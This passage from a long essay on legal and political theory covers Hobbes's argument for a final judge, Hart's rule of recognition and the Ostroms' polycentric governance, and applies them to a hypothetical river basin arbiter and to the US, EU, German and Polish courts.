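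Logic also allows for a lawmaker that can bind itself. In *Formalism and Rule-Scepticism*, Hart compared two kinds of all-powerful parliament, which he likened to two ideas of an all-powerful God. One can do anything at every moment, and therefore can't limit its own future power. The other can limit its own future power, but only once. Britain has the first kind because its courts and officials accept a rule to that effect, and they could have accepted a different one.

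If the law's authority doesn't come from a commander, it must come from something else. The crop ban is valid because the river authority made it, and the river authority may make rules because the charter authorizes it to. But something must also make the charter law, which threatens a regress. *In Defense of Hart's Supposedly Refuted Theory of Rules* describes this regress and Hart's way of stopping it, the rule of recognition, which officials share for telling what counts as law. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Legal Positivism* lists two accompanying rules, one for changing the law and one for deciding whether somebody has broken it.

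The rule of recognition exists because officials use it and criticize those who don't, not because a higher authority made it. Hart contrasted such a rule with a habit. Everybody in a town may go to the cinema on Saturdays without thinking it wrong to stay at home. When people share a rule, they object to those who break it, and even the offenders mostly accept that the objection is fair. The regress therefore ends in a practice the group shares, which no single member has to control.

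This may seem circular, because the officials who sustain the rule get their status from it. *Norberto Bobbio*, an essay on the Italian political theorist, calls a similar dilemma the "Hobbes challenge". If politics needs law and all law comes from politics, the only options seem to be a vicious circle and an infinite regress. The circularity is less worrying if the practice develops gradually. Hart's players kept score together before there was an official scorer, and they didn't need anyone's authorization to start.

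Some lawyers still side with Austin. Morrison (2016), in *Law Is the Command of the Sovereign*, argues that even the law of contracts must ultimately consist of commands backed by force. Hart didn't deny that force matters or that appeals run out. He conceded in *Formalism and Rule-Scepticism* that no set of rules can supply a remedy for every breach. He and Hobbes disagree less than it first appears, since both accept that somebody gives the last ruling in a case. Hobbes thought no law could limit that person, while Hart thought the ruling could break the law and everybody could know it.

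### Hampton and Kavka on the regress

The philosopher Jean Hampton took Hobbes's regress more seriously than Hart did, roughly because knowing that a final ruling is wrong is not much use if nobody can do anything about it. However good a constitution is, people have to decide what it requires, and they may disagree. But in *Hobbes and the Social Contract Tradition* (1986), she argued that Hobbes's own solution fails. He let subjects resist a sovereign who threatens their lives, and he thought their duty to obey ends when the sovereign no longer protects them. Subjects have to judge for themselves when that has happened, so the absolute sovereign keeps power only while enough of them cooperate, and doesn't have the last word.

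Hobbes's contemporary Bishop Bramhall also saw the problem and called *Leviathan* a "Rebell's Catechism". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that commentators still disagree about whether the problem ruins Hobbes's theory.

Hampton later argued, in *Democracy and the Rule of Law* (1994), that modern democracies have turned this dependence into a procedure. Officials make and apply laws under a set of rules, and unhappy citizens can vote to change the rules or the officials, whereas Hobbes's subjects would have to take up arms.

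Kavka agreed with Hobbes that people need government but not that it must be absolute. In *Hobbesian Moral and Political Theory* (1986), he treated the claim that divided or limited governments collapse into civil war as a prediction, and found that the record of stable constitutional states counts against it. Treating the claim as a prediction seems right. Hobbes showed that disputes over limits can destroy a government, but not that they usually do, and he had far fewer constitutional governments to study than Kavka did.

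In Hampton's argument, the people can remove anyone who badly decides a case about a clinic's tap or what "basin safety" means for the river authority. This is enough to keep those who decide such questions from being absolute, without putting a single judge in their place. It doesn't make the people a new sovereign, because a scattered population can't decide these questions itself.

### One arbiter with all three jobs

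Hobbes failed to prove that every lasting order has a ruler, but the river basin's authorities may create one anyway. Logic doesn't require them to have one judge who is final for every dispute. If they take every dispute to the same arbiter and allow no appeal, however, they have chosen to have one. The objection about the quantifier shift then no longer helps them, because their own arrangement supplies the premise that Hobbes's argument was missing.

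They may also have broken the loop without noticing. Suppose three authorities vote to dismiss the arbiter, and the river authority, which has done well out of the arbiter's rulings, complains that the other three gave too little notice. That is a dispute about the charter, so it goes to the arbiter. Disputes over whether the auditors may inspect the arbiter's records, or over the next amendment, would go there too. Every check on the arbiter therefore depends on the arbiter's own rulings, even though the checks form a circle on paper. Hobbes's remark about Parliament is correct here, because the arbiter controls how the authorities can control it.

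A well-intentioned arbiter might well rule against itself and leave, but the units would then have removed it only because it agreed to go. To restore the loop, they need another body that can decide whether a check on the arbiter is valid. That body could be quite small and needn't have the final say on anything else. But it must decide independently of the arbiter, and the people who run the basin must act on its decision when the arbiter disagrees.

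Enforcement makes the problem worse. Hobbes mocked lawyers who wanted to leave force with the king and justice with Parliament, since he thought no state could survive if its judges didn't command its force. *Locating Sovereignty* likewise notes that the power to enforce must follow the authority to decide. If the towns' engineers carried out only the rulings they liked, the engineers would have the last word. But the arbiter's rulings can be enforced without the arbiter controlling the valves. Courts in most countries have no army, and officials with their own chain of command usually do as the judges say. If the arbiter operates the valves itself, the engineers lose the chance to refuse a ruling.

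Rules that others wrote could also come to count as the arbiter's own. Hobbes argued that when a conqueror lets a province keep its old laws, they become the conqueror's laws, because a rule is made law by the authority that keeps it in force, whoever first wrote it. By that reasoning, the towns' bylaws are the arbiter's laws if it could strike them down and chooses not to. This goes too far if the arbiter may cancel only bylaws that conflict with the charter, since the towns then still decide everything the charter leaves open. But if nobody can correct the arbiter's reading of the charter, only its own restraint stops it from finding a conflict whenever it would prefer a different bylaw.

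Hart's reply still has some force, because even this arbiter has legal authority only while the people who run the basin accept it. Its rulings stop being law if enough engineers, treasurers and clinic managers stop treating them as law for long enough, whatever the charter says. As long as those people work the valves and hold the money, the arbiter can keep its office only by staying within what they will tolerate.

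If the arbiter operates the valves itself, it can still control where the water goes after the engineers reject its authority. Hart could rightly say that the basin no longer had a legal system, only a machine that distributes water, but being right about the law would not help the downstream town. An arbiter that controls the pipes and the money may not need most people to obey it, which even Austin's sovereign did.

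## The Ostroms' case for law without a sovereign

Vincent Ostrom agreed with Hobbes that rules need enforcers with powers that other people lack. In *The Meaning of American Federalism*, he called this a Faustian bargain, because people have to rely on force, an instrument of evil, to live together in peace. But he denied that a single authority had to hold all the force, and he worked out an alternative, mostly by studying constitutions. His wife, Elinor Ostrom, who won the 2009 Nobel prize in economics, studied how farmers and herders govern the water and pasture they share.

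### Rules that no ruler made

Before Hobbes introduces the sovereign in *Leviathan*, he lists nineteen rules for living in peace, several of which concern arbiters. Under these rules, people who disagree should take their dispute to an arbiter, and nobody is fit to judge his own case or any case in which he would profit from one side's victory. Hobbes thought anyone could work out the rules by asking how they would want others to treat them, but he considered them mere words unless backed by force.

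Ostrom argued that any constitution with a single supreme authority breaks Hobbes's own rule that no one should judge their own case, because someone with a complaint about an absolute sovereign can take it only to the sovereign. Hobbes answered that sovereigns are accountable to God and that negligent ones bring rebellion on themselves. Ostrom found little comfort in this, since successful rebels also need force to govern and end up creating an autocracy of their own.

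Hobbes allowed that an assembly of all the citizens could be sovereign. Ostrom also objected to this, pointing out that people can't govern by assembly until they agree on who may attend, where and when to meet, how many must be present, and how to count the votes. The assembly can hardly settle these questions by voting, because without the answers nobody knows what counts as a vote. Even the simplest democracy therefore depends on rules that no sovereign made.

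A defender of Hobbes could accept this but say it matters only on the first day, because once the assembly exists, it can change its own quorum or expel half its members. That's a fair reply, since an agreement made before there is a ruler limits the ruler later only if the ruler can't rewrite it alone. But much of Ostrom's theory of constitutions is about how to prevent rulers from doing so.

### Charters that officials can't change alone

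Ostrom took his "general theory of limited constitutions" from *The Federalist*, the essays in which Alexander Hamilton, James Madison and John Jay defended the draft American constitution. One objection to the theory is Hobbes's point that a ruler can't bind himself, which Ostrom also found in Rousseau. In his 1972 paper, Ostrom answered that this holds only if the government is a single body. If it consists of several independent bodies, some officials can enforce the constitution against others.

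Suppose the basin's charter is a limited constitution, and the river authority has banned a farmer's crop. The farmer thinks fertilizer has nothing to do with "basin safety" and sues. The court doesn't answer to the river authority. If the court agrees with the farmer, the ban is void, and an official who has already ploughed up the crop is personally liable for the damage. The river authority can't redefine "basin safety" in response, because changing the charter takes a separate procedure that officials don't control. If the court is slow, the farmer can also turn to the town, which has powers of its own.

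For Vincent Ostrom, a right to due process of law means that an ordinary citizen can start a case and command the services of judges against other officials, including other judges. Citizens also take part in government through juries and elections. He thought some of them must also be willing to defy a law they consider unconstitutional, and to accept the punishment if their challenge fails. The constitution then needs no guardian above everyone else, because many people have a reason to defend some part of it and the means to do so.

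Hamilton identified a further difficulty with enforcing rules between governments. Under the Articles of Confederation, the first American constitution, Congress could pass resolutions but had to rely on the states to carry them out. Punishing a state that refused would have hurt its innocent inhabitants along with the people responsible. If the arbiter cut off the upstream town's water until the town paid for the flood wall, residents who had voted to pay would lose their water too. Hamilton proposed that every government apply its laws to individuals, so the arbiter might order the town's treasurer to release the money. This is fairer, but it gives the arbiter direct power over people inside the towns, which makes the limits on its authority more important.

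Ostrom didn't think such a constitution would run by itself. Hamilton had left its upkeep to "the prudence and firmness of the people". Alexis de Tocqueville, the French observer of American democracy, thought nobody could copy the American constitution without something like the colonists' 150 years of practice in provincial government. Ostrom conceded that using power to check power can produce stalemate and, in the worst case, a war between factions. The United States had such a war in 1861. Still, a few working constitutions are enough to refute Hobbes's claim that unified power is "the only way" to keep order, though they don't show that divided power is safe everywhere.

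### Courts without a chief

Polanyi had described judges as independent people working under common rules. Ostrom argued that they need a shared legal vocabulary, shared standards for judging a case, and shared methods of reasoning to produce a coherent body of law without giving each other orders. A judge has to state the facts and give reasons, which appeal judges and the rest of the profession then criticize. Ostrom thought the system could cope with courts contradicting each other as long as they disagreed on only a few issues. He expected better decisions from open argument among independent colleagues than from "underlings in a unified command structure".

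People sometimes set up courts without any government. Ostrom relied here on *The Logic of the Law* (1971), in which the economist Gordon Tullock reasoned that traders who expect to keep dealing with each other have a reason to agree on an arbitrator if that costs less than an official court. Many trades and professional societies have such arrangements, as does organized crime, whose members can't realistically take their disputes to official courts.

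Ostrom traced Western law to a quarrel over jurisdiction. He followed the legal historian Harold Berman, who dated its origin to 1075, when Pope Gregory VII tried to make the Church independent of secular rulers. Popes and kings contested the limits of each other's authority for centuries afterwards, and Western ideas of independent courts and legal procedure grew out of that contest. Hobbes considered the same quarrel a disease of the state. Ostrom admitted that the wars continued too, so both men may have been right.

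American courts do have a chief, however: the Supreme Court. Ostrom had no objection to its having the last word on whether a law is constitutional, and in 1991 he criticized it for using that power too little in Garcia, a case about Congress and the states. His theory can accommodate one court at the top if the other branches of government and the people who amend the constitution have powers that the court can't take over.

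### Party bosses and the three conditions

Polanyi called polycentric orders spontaneous. Ostrom disliked the word because it suggests that they form and last without deliberate effort, which he thought they require. But in 1972 he set out three conditions under which he thought people would make that effort.

People must be free to enter and leave. In a market, anyone can start a firm or close one. In government, a community can set up a new town or water district if the existing ones serve it badly. The people within the order must also have their own reasons to enforce its rules, as the farmer has when suing over the crop ban. Finally, they need an orderly way to revise the rules when circumstances change. Aligica and Tarko point out that this takes knowledge as well as a procedure, because people can't repair a rule unless they understand its effects.

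An order can lose these qualities while its constitution stays the same. Ostrom's example was the late nineteenth-century party boss, who in several American cities and states controlled the list of candidates for every important office. The mayor, council and judges kept their separate legal powers but used them as the boss told them to. The boss was a clear case of a hidden apex, because he held no office that gave him this authority.

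Reformers tried to solve the problem by electing better people. In a phrase of the time that Ostrom borrowed, they "faded like morning glories", because they needed the same kind of political machine to stay in office. Changing the rules did help. Primary elections let any dissident challenge the party's chosen candidates, which restored free entry. No boss ever controlled the whole country, which Ostrom attributed to the large number of separate governments and elections a boss would have had to win.

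By Ostrom's definition, a city run by a boss is monocentric even if the boss is kind and honest. Electing honest men did little to change that, and if the arbiter gained a boss's power over the basin, replacing it with an even better-intentioned system would do just as little.

### Farmers as judges

In *Governing the Commons*, Elinor Ostrom (1990) studied communities in Switzerland, Japan, Spain and the Philippines that shared pastures, forests or irrigation canals. The youngest of their institutions was more than a hundred years old and the oldest more than a thousand. Members had strong reasons to cheat. A Spanish farmer who stole water in a dry season might save an entire crop, and fines were usually a small fraction of what a cheat could gain. Yet most people kept the rules, and the users did much of the monitoring themselves.

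The systems that lasted had a quick, cheap and local way to settle disputes, both between users and between users and officials. Speed matters because a farmer who would need a year in court to recover one night's water will probably just take it back. Lasting systems that belonged to a larger river or forest were also nested, with small groups running their own stretch and a wider body dealing with whatever affected several of them. In 2009, Michael Cox, Gwen Arnold and Sergio Villamayor-Tomás reviewed more than a hundred later studies and found that about two-thirds supported Elinor Ostrom's list of features.

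The best-known local court of this kind is the Water Tribunal of Valencia, in eastern Spain. Fairén Guillén, who sat beside its members for years as an honorary judge, describes it affectionately in *The Oral and Efficient Process Before the Thousand-Year-Old The Valencian Water Tribunal*. The eight judges are all working farmers, one from each of the communities that run the local irrigation canals. They meet every Thursday at noon in the street outside the cathedral. A water guard or a neighbour accuses somebody of an offence such as diverting water or damaging a channel. The judges question both sides aloud and then vote in front of the crowd, so quietly that in twenty-five years Fairén Guillén never heard what they said. They can impose fines and damages, or order the loser to rebuild the channel. Nobody can appeal, because the crop would die before a higher court could rule.

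These judges' rulings are final, but their power is otherwise limited. They may decide only who gets the water and related incidents, while ordinary courts decide questions of ownership. Members of each community elect their judge at a general meeting, according to Cultural Valencia's *Water Court*. The community's own ordinances, whose written form the Tribunal de las Aguas dates to the early eighteenth century, determine whether a judge may serve again. A community that dislikes its judge can therefore choose another when the term ends, although it has no say over the other seven. The judges also farm under the same rules, so a bad ruling can affect their own irrigation.

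In Törbel, a Swiss village of about 600 people, the citizens vote on the rules for the alpine pasture, and the cattle owners elect the officials who impose fines. A regulation of 1517 says that nobody may send more cows up the mountain in summer than they can feed in winter. The official could keep half of each fine, which gave him a reason to enforce the rule. Hobbes's rules forbid a judge to profit from the result, and in most courts such an arrangement would be a bad idea. In Törbel there was little room for abuse because the herdsmen had to count every family's cows anyway to share out the cheese.

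Hobbes could object that all these communities had a state above them. James I of Aragon, who conquered Valencia in the 1230s, confirmed the irrigation customs he found there and later let the irrigators collect the customary penalties. Spanish governments have recognized the tribunal ever since. Historians have also studied how far the canals governed themselves, and Peris-Albentosa (2015) argues in *Las huertas valencianas* that research since the 1980s requires updating Elinor Ostrom's account. Ostrom never claimed that these communities had no state, and her list of features includes a government that recognizes the users' right to make their own rules.

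So Valencia is poor evidence that law can do without a sovereign. More importantly for the basin, it is good evidence that a court can be the only one of its kind, allow no appeal, and last for centuries without ruling the communities whose disputes it settles.

### The sole agent

Vincent Ostrom's own theory gives reason to doubt that the basin's arbiter would be fine too. Discussing the officials who act for an assembly between meetings, he warned that a democracy with only one such agent runs a great risk that the agent "will become the effective sovereign". He thought limits hold only if people rely on several agents. An arbiter that settles jurisdiction, enforces agreements and interprets the charter for all four authorities is their sole agent in most of what they do together.

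It also does badly on his three conditions. If every dispute must go to this arbiter, nobody can set up a rival court. If the arbiter detects every breach and collects every debt, the authorities have little reason to watch each other, and they will probably get worse at it. They can still revise the charter, but only under the arbiter's interpretation of the rules for revising it. The arbiter would also judge disputes about its own conduct, as Hobbes's sovereign does.

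Having a single arbiter in one field also risks leading to a single authority in others. Aligica and Tarko attribute to Ostrom the conjecture that polycentric and monocentric arrangements both tend to spread, so that one monocentric part of a society puts pressure on the rest. The Los Angeles courts that came to make water policy fit this conjecture, but Valencia, where judges still decide only about water, does not. Wagner (2005), in *Self-governance, polycentrism, and federalism*, goes further, saying that on Ostrom's theory, mixing hierarchy into a polycentric society is likely to cause conflict. He also says that the polycentric approach removes government as "a locus of ultimate knowledge and final authority". A superintelligent arbiter whose decisions couldn't be appealed would come close to restoring both.

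As Ostrom stated it, then, the reply to Hobbes defends orders with many judges and many enforcers, not the basin's single arbiter.

A polycentric theorist could still defend the use of a single arbiter, as long as others were allowed. Suppose the four authorities, under the safer version of their charter, all take their disputes to the same superintelligent system because it's the best available, as all the traders in a town might use the same good arbitrator. Suppose the charter also lets either side insist on a different judge, chosen by lot from a list that all four have approved. The system would then have no monopoly, and it would lose the work after a few bad rulings. Ostrom allowed monocentric elements in a mostly polycentric order, and he could have accepted this one. The defence covers settling jurisdiction and interpreting the charter, but not enforcement, because an arbiter that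 controls the valves can make the other judges' rulings worthless.

The weak point is that the other judges might not be competent. Voters could always reject a boss's candidates in principle, but they seldom managed to until primary elections gave them a practical way. In the same way, the right to insist on another judge has no practical value if only the system has decided water cases for thirty years. The authorities would have to send some real disputes to the other judges to keep them in practice. Those judges would sometimes make mistakes that the system would have avoided, and some farmer or patient would be harmed.

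## What courts did with the power to draw boundaries

Vincent Ostrom could accept one court at the top as long as other bodies kept powers that the court couldn't take over. A follower of Hobbes would expect the court to gradually take them over anyway. Three courts have drawn boundaries between governments for long enough to test both views: the Supreme Court of the United States, the Court of Justice of the European Union, and the Appellate Body of the World Trade Organization (WTO), which heard appeals in trade disputes between countries. All three decided how far their own authority reached, and none had soldiers to enforce its rulings.

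### Brutus and Hamilton

Americans argued about this before their Supreme Court existed. While New York was deciding whether to ratify the draft constitution, an opponent who called himself Brutus attacked the proposed court in a newspaper. He was most likely Robert Yates, a New York judge, according to Teaching American History's introduction to *Brutus 15*.

*Brutus XV* (1788) complained that Supreme Court judges would decide how far the powers of Congress extend and that nobody could correct them. English judges also had secure posts, but the House of Lords could overturn their decisions, and Parliament could pass a new law explaining what an old one meant. The American judges would face neither check. Congress could remove them for crimes, but not for being wrong or incompetent. Brutus expected that men in that position would soon feel "independent of heaven itself."

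Brutus also described how the court would enlarge the national government at the states' expense, "gradually, and by insensible degrees". Most cases would be private quarrels that the public didn't follow, so a long line of precedents, each supporting the next, could build up before anybody noticed. Congress would pass laws that reached a little further each time, and the judges would approve them. If the states objected, the same judges would decide the dispute. In *Brutus XI* (1788), he had already warned that the judges would follow the "spirit" of the constitution as well as its wording, and that their opinions would "have the force of law". Hoadly had said much the same about interpreters in general, and Brutus added a prediction of how it would happen.

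Alexander Hamilton answered two months later in *The Federalist 78* (1788). He wrote that the president commands the army and Congress controls the money, whereas judges have "neither force nor will, but merely judgment" and need the president's help to carry out their decisions. He denied that the power to void a legislature's acts makes a court superior to the legislature. He argued that the constitution expresses the will of the people, so a judge who prefers it to a statute is obeying them. He expected strict rules and precedents to limit judges' discretion. In a later essay, according to the University of Louisville's *On the Judiciary*, he pointed to impeachment as an answer to courts that encroach on the legislature. The Senate has never removed a Supreme Court justice.

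Hamilton's essay became far better known than its rival. Slonim (2006), in *Brutus' Neglected Thesis*, quotes a scholar who ranks it second only to Marbury v. Madison as the classic defence of the Court's power to strike down acts of Congress. The Court first used that power in Marbury, in 1803.

Hamilton argued that judges couldn't overpower Congress or the president, but Brutus was worried about the states. He thought judges wouldn't need to overpower the other branches, because all three belonged to the national government and could gain power together as the states declined. A judge's lack of an army gives a state little protection if the president will lend one. Hamilton also wrote that liberty would have "every thing to fear" from a judiciary united with either of the other branches. An arbiter that also works the valves and collects the money would be a nearly complete union of this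 kind.

### The Supreme Court and the states

The Constitution made federal law supreme over state law, but it didn't expressly let the Supreme Court overturn the decisions of state courts. Congress gave the Court that power by statute in 1789. Virginia's highest court rejected it in 1815, in a case about land that had belonged to an English lord. The Virginia judges agreed that the Constitution bound them, but they thought state and federal courts were separate systems and neither could give the other orders.

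The Supreme Court replied in Martin v. Hunter's Lessee (1816) that the Constitution would mean different things in different states if no single court could review the state courts' decisions. It then upheld the trial court's judgment directly, so it didn't have to send the Virginia judges another order that they would probably have refused. This was the situation Hart described, in which a court settles a doubt about its own authority and its answer becomes law because the country accepts it.

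States could still ignore a ruling if the president let them. In 1832 the Court held that Georgia's laws had no force on Cherokee land and that the state had wrongly imprisoned two missionaries. Georgia kept them in prison until they accepted a pardon the next year, and President Andrew Jackson did nothing to free them. In 1957 the governor of Arkansas used the state's National Guard to keep nine black pupils out of a school in Little Rock, and President Dwight Eisenhower sent paratroopers to get them in. Hamilton was right that the judges depended on the executive, but the president, rather than the losing state, chose whether to enforce a ruling.

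The states can together reverse a ruling by ratifying a constitutional amendment, but this is hard. In 1793 the Court let a South Carolinian sue Georgia, and within two years enough states had ratified an amendment to overturn the decision. Amendments have reversed only a handful of rulings since, because thirteen of today's fifty states can block an amendment. The states also do not choose the judges, whom the president nominates and the Senate confirms. Since 1913, voters rather than state legislatures have elected the senators.

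### Garcia and the umpire who stepped back

Congress may regulate commerce "among the several states", and the growth of this power looks a lot like what Brutus predicted. In 1942 the Court let Congress penalize an Ohio farmer for growing too much wheat, even though the extra wheat was for use on his own farm, because many farmers doing the same would affect the national market.

By the 1980s it was unclear whether even the states' own governments had any protection from this power. In Garcia v. San Antonio Metropolitan Transit Authority (1985), the Court considered whether federal rules on wages and hours covered the employees of a city's transit authority. Nine years earlier it had ruled that Congress couldn't impose such rules on the states' traditional functions, but it now reversed itself by five votes to four. Justice Harry Blackmun could find no workable way to define what Congress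 may not regulate. In his view, the framers had mostly relied on the structure of the national government to protect the states, since each state has two senators and a share of the votes for president and can use them to defend itself in national politics.

In a chapter of *The Meaning of American Federalism*, Vincent Ostrom called this the eclipse of federalism. The closest match to Blackmun's argument he could find among the framers was an essay by Madison, but Madison had also counted the limited list of national powers as one of the constitution's federal features. Ostrom thought elections were a weak safeguard because they only loosely determine what governments do, and because Congress can change many of the rules for electing its members. If Congress may regulate whatever "affects or is affected by" interstate commerce, he could see no part of American life that it could not regulate.

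If Congress, the president and the courts can settle among themselves how much authority the national government has, the likely result is what Ostrom called the central-government trap. Officials have bigger ambitions than abilities, so they claim more power than they can use well. Congress announces a goal such as clean air and leaves an agency to write the rules. The rules multiply, and state and local officials trade their responsibilities for national money. People then seek exemptions or evade the rules, although nobody intended any of this.

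He thought federal judges had joined in. In school desegregation cases, they had gone from striking down unlawful rules to ordering districts to carry out whole programmes, such as busing pupils between schools, and they could punish disobedience as contempt. Such judges, he wrote, are "rule makers, rule enforcers, and rule adjudicators" at the same time, which is also a fair description of the basin's arbiter. The example is awkward for his side because many of those districts had segregated their pupils by law for generations, and local self-government had done nothing for black families. A strong arbiter may dominate the units and still be the only protection for some of their residents.

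Ostrom admitted that his analysis was conjectural, and the states later fared better than he expected. Within months of Garcia, Congress changed the law to let states and cities give their workers time off instead of overtime pay, which is the kind of political protection Blackmun had in mind. The states regained judicial protection in the 1990s, but only because the Court, after presidents had appointed several new justices, chose to enforce limits on Congress again. It ruled that Congress couldn't order states to pass laws or make local police run federal checks on gun buyers, and it struck down a federal ban on guns near schools because the link to commerce was too weak.

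Garcia also came close to the remedy Brutus had wanted, which was to let the legislature interpret the constitution because voters can throw out a legislature that exceeds its powers. Ostrom feared centralization as much as Brutus did, but he thought leaving the question to the legislature would bring it about. Congress is a party to any dispute over its own powers, so Brutus's remedy lets one side judge its own case. Hamilton's remedy avoids this by using a separate judge, but the two sides can hardly ever correct that judge.

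Brutus's prediction was about half right. National power grew enormously, and the Court approved most of the growth. But the Court also resisted for decades, and struck down several of Franklin Roosevelt's main economic laws in the 1930s before giving way. Wars, the income tax and the Great Depression probably did more than any judge to move power to Washington. The states survived and still run most of the country's schools, police and criminal courts.

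### How the European court became supreme

Six countries signed the Treaty of Rome in 1957 to create a common market. The treaty gave the Court of Justice the task of making sure that everyone observed the law in applying it. National judges could ask the Court what the treaty meant, and the highest national courts had to. No clause made the treaty superior to national law or let private people enforce it.

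The Court supplied both rules itself. In 1963 it ruled on a complaint by a Dutch company, Van Gend en Loos, that it had to pay a higher import duty on a chemical than the treaty allowed. Three of the six governments argued that the treaty created obligations between states and that a company couldn't rely on it. The Court held that individuals could enforce such provisions in their own national courts, a doctrine called direct effect. The next year it ruled in the case of Flaminio Costa, an Italian lawyer who had refused to pay a small electricity bill because he objected to the nationalization of the industry. The Court held that the treaty overrides even later national laws, a doctrine called primacy. It reasoned that the treaty would otherwise have different force in different states, which was nearly what the American court had told Virginia.

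National judges made these doctrines work. When a national judge asks the Court a question and applies the answer, the ruling becomes part of a national judgment, so a government that ignores it is disobeying its own courts. In *Establishing the Supremacy of European Law* (2001), the political scientist Karen Alter argued that lower courts had a motive to take part because referring questions to Luxembourg let them get around higher courts.

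The governments could have reversed the doctrines only by amending the treaty, which required every government to agree. The same unanimity rule protects the arbiter's rulings in the less safe version of the basin's charter. In 2007 the governments even acknowledged primacy in a declaration attached to the Lisbon Treaty, though not in the treaty itself.

The Court also decides when a government has a veto. Poland brought seven actions against a set of EU climate laws, arguing that they were mostly about tax or affected the structure of its energy supply. Such laws require the governments' unanimous approval, which would have let Poland block them alone. The Court of Justice of the European Union's *Treibhausgasemissionen* (2026) reports that the Court dismissed all seven actions on 12 November. It held that the choice of procedure depends on a law's aim and content, not its probable effects,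 because assessing those in advance is necessarily speculative. The rule is sensible for human judges, but it gives a member state no veto over a law that turns out to change its energy supply, unless the Court also thinks the law was meant to do so.

Even national security, which the treaties leave to each state, isn't wholly outside the Court's reach. In *Bukla (C-26/25)*, Matevžič (2026) describes a case about secret evidence against foreigners in Hungary as the latest to reinforce primacy. Matevžič's organization, the Hungarian Helsinki Committee, has spent seven years litigating and advocating against such secrecy.

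### The German reservation

Germany's Federal Constitutional Court never fully accepted the primacy of European law. In 1970 the Court of Justice said that European law overrides even national constitutions. The German judges replied in 1974 that they would check European law against German basic rights so long as Europe had no adequate protection of its own. Lawyers know the case as Solange, German for "so long as". The Court of Justice meanwhile developed case law on rights, and in 1986 the German judges said they would stop checking so long as that protection continued. Neither court conceded that the other was supreme, but the threat of German review probably improved European law.

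The German court made a broader claim in 1993, when it approved the Maastricht Treaty, which created the European Union. The Union has only the powers that its members gave it, and Germany gave its share through a German law. The judges concluded that they could decide how much Germany had given, and that EU acts outside those limits wouldn't bind Germany. This is a strong argument, since an agent normally doesn't get to decide how far its own mandate extends. The Court of Justice has an equally strong argument, because the Union would have different powers in each country if every national court did the same.

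The German court threatened to use this power for almost thirty years before it did so in May 2020, in a case about the European Central Bank's purchases of more than two trillion euros of government bonds. The Court of Justice had approved the programme. The German judges called its reasoning incomprehensible and said that both that court and the bank had exceeded their powers. Germany's central bank would have to stop taking part unless the European Central Bank showed within three months that it had weighed the economic side effects.

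The German court forced the European bank to explain itself but didn't stop any purchases. The bank let the German authorities see documents about its deliberations, and the German parliament declared itself satisfied. The European Commission, the EU's executive, later opened proceedings against Germany and dropped them after the German government promised to respect the primacy of EU law. The German court never withdrew its claim.

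### Poland's two arbiters

The much uglier Polish conflict began in 2015 with a fight over who sat on the Constitutional Tribunal (Szczerbiak, 2026, *What is at stake in Poland's constitutional tribunal dispute?*). The outgoing parliament hurriedly appointed five judges before any of their seats was vacant. The incoming Law and Justice party refused to recognize any of the five and elected its own. The tribunal ruled that three of the original appointments were lawful, but the new government ignored the ruling and gradually filled the court with its nominees.

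The Court of Justice then ordered Poland to suspend a new body for disciplining judges. In July 2021 the reshaped tribunal held that such orders were unconstitutional, and in October, at the prime minister's request, it held that parts of the EU treaties conflicted with the Polish constitution, which took precedence. The Court imposed daily fines for disobeying its order, according to XYZ's *ECJ ruling*. The fines started at a million euros. The Court had no soldiers to enforce them, but the Commission collected them by withholding EU money due to Poland.

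The Court of Justice of the European Union ruled on the Polish tribunal itself in Commission v Poland on 18 December 2025. The Court's *Rule of law* (2025) explains that national courts can't decide the limits of the Union's powers, because those questions belong exclusively to the EU's own courts. A national court with doubts may raise them "only in the context of a dialogue with the Court", and the Court of Justice always has the final word. The Court also found that the Polish tribunal wasn't independent and impartial, because three of its judges and its president had been appointed irregularly. The German court has claimed the right to override the primacy of EU law by appealing to constitutional identity or by checking whether the EU has exceeded its powers. *ECJ Reprimands Polish Constitutional Court and Denies its Independence* (Wahl, 2026) points out that the judgment bars national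 courts from doing either.

The tribunal replied that the Court of Justice's judgment rested on a false premise about primacy (Brussels Signal, *EU's top court rules that Polish constitutional court is illegitimate*, 2025). In September 2026 it ruled that the Court of Justice may not assess the appointment of Polish judges (Rzeczpospolita, *TK uderza w TSUE*, 2026). Beata Szydło, a former Law and Justice prime minister, objected that "a few EU judges" were placing themselves above the Polish constitution. But Law and Justice had lost power in 2023, and the new government welcomed the Court of Justice's judgment (Notes from Poland, *Polish constitutional tribunal violated European law, rules EU court*, 2025), so Polish voters did more than the Court to change Poland's official position.

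They didn't give Poland a working tribunal. The new government refused to recognize the tribunal and ignored its rulings. Notes from Poland's *Chaos at Poland's constitutional court* (2026) reports that government-backed judges tried to suspend the chief justice on 30 October 2026. His supporters cut through the fence with a power tool, and police kept him out of the grounds. President Karol Nawrocki, an ally of the opposition, turned his plane around on the way to Senegal and pushed past a judge to get into the building, as videos cited in *Polish president in physical confrontation with judges* (2026) show. Bukowski (2026), in *Poland's Endless Battle for Justice*, concludes that more than a decade of conflict has left the country without an accepted constitutional arbiter.

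In this story, as Hobbes would expect, people who can't agree on who the final judge is end up pushing each other in a doorway. But the story gives less support to his conclusion that a single final judge would settle such conflicts. Poland had a single final interpreter of its constitution in 2015, and the parties fought over its seats because whoever held them could win so many other disputes.

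The case is also a poor test of whether two real courts can share authority. Jaraczewski and Pech (2026), in *Kangaroo Courts and EU Law*, ask whether the Court of Justice made a category error by taking the tribunal's decisions seriously. If the tribunal was only an arm of the government, its dispute with the Court of Justice was an ordinary conflict between a government and a court.

### Can two courts both have the last word?

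Constitutional pluralism is the view, held by several legal theorists, that Europe has no supreme court and doesn't need one. Its founder, the Scottish legal philosopher Neil MacCormick, built on Hart's idea that law rests on what officials accept. In *Questioning Sovereignty* (1999), he argued that European and national law are separate systems, each with its own ultimate rule. EU officials treat the treaties as supreme, German judges treat the German constitution as supreme, and both are right within their own systems. MacCormick at first accepted that a clash between the systems might have no legal answer, though he later thought international law could supply one.

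To give judges more guidance, Mattias Kumm proposed in *The Jurisprudence of Constitutional Conflict* (2005) that national courts should normally apply EU law even when it conflicts with their own constitutions, and refuse only when it clearly violates a specific and essential constitutional commitment. He argued that they should refuse less often as the Union becomes more democratic and protects rights better. Miguel Poiares Maduro, who served as an advocate general, advising the Court of Justice, compared the courts to melodies in counterpoint. In *Contrapunctual Law* (2003), he asked each court to give reasons that courts elsewhere in the Union could also adopt, so that a German court could reject an EU act only on grounds it would accept from a Polish one.

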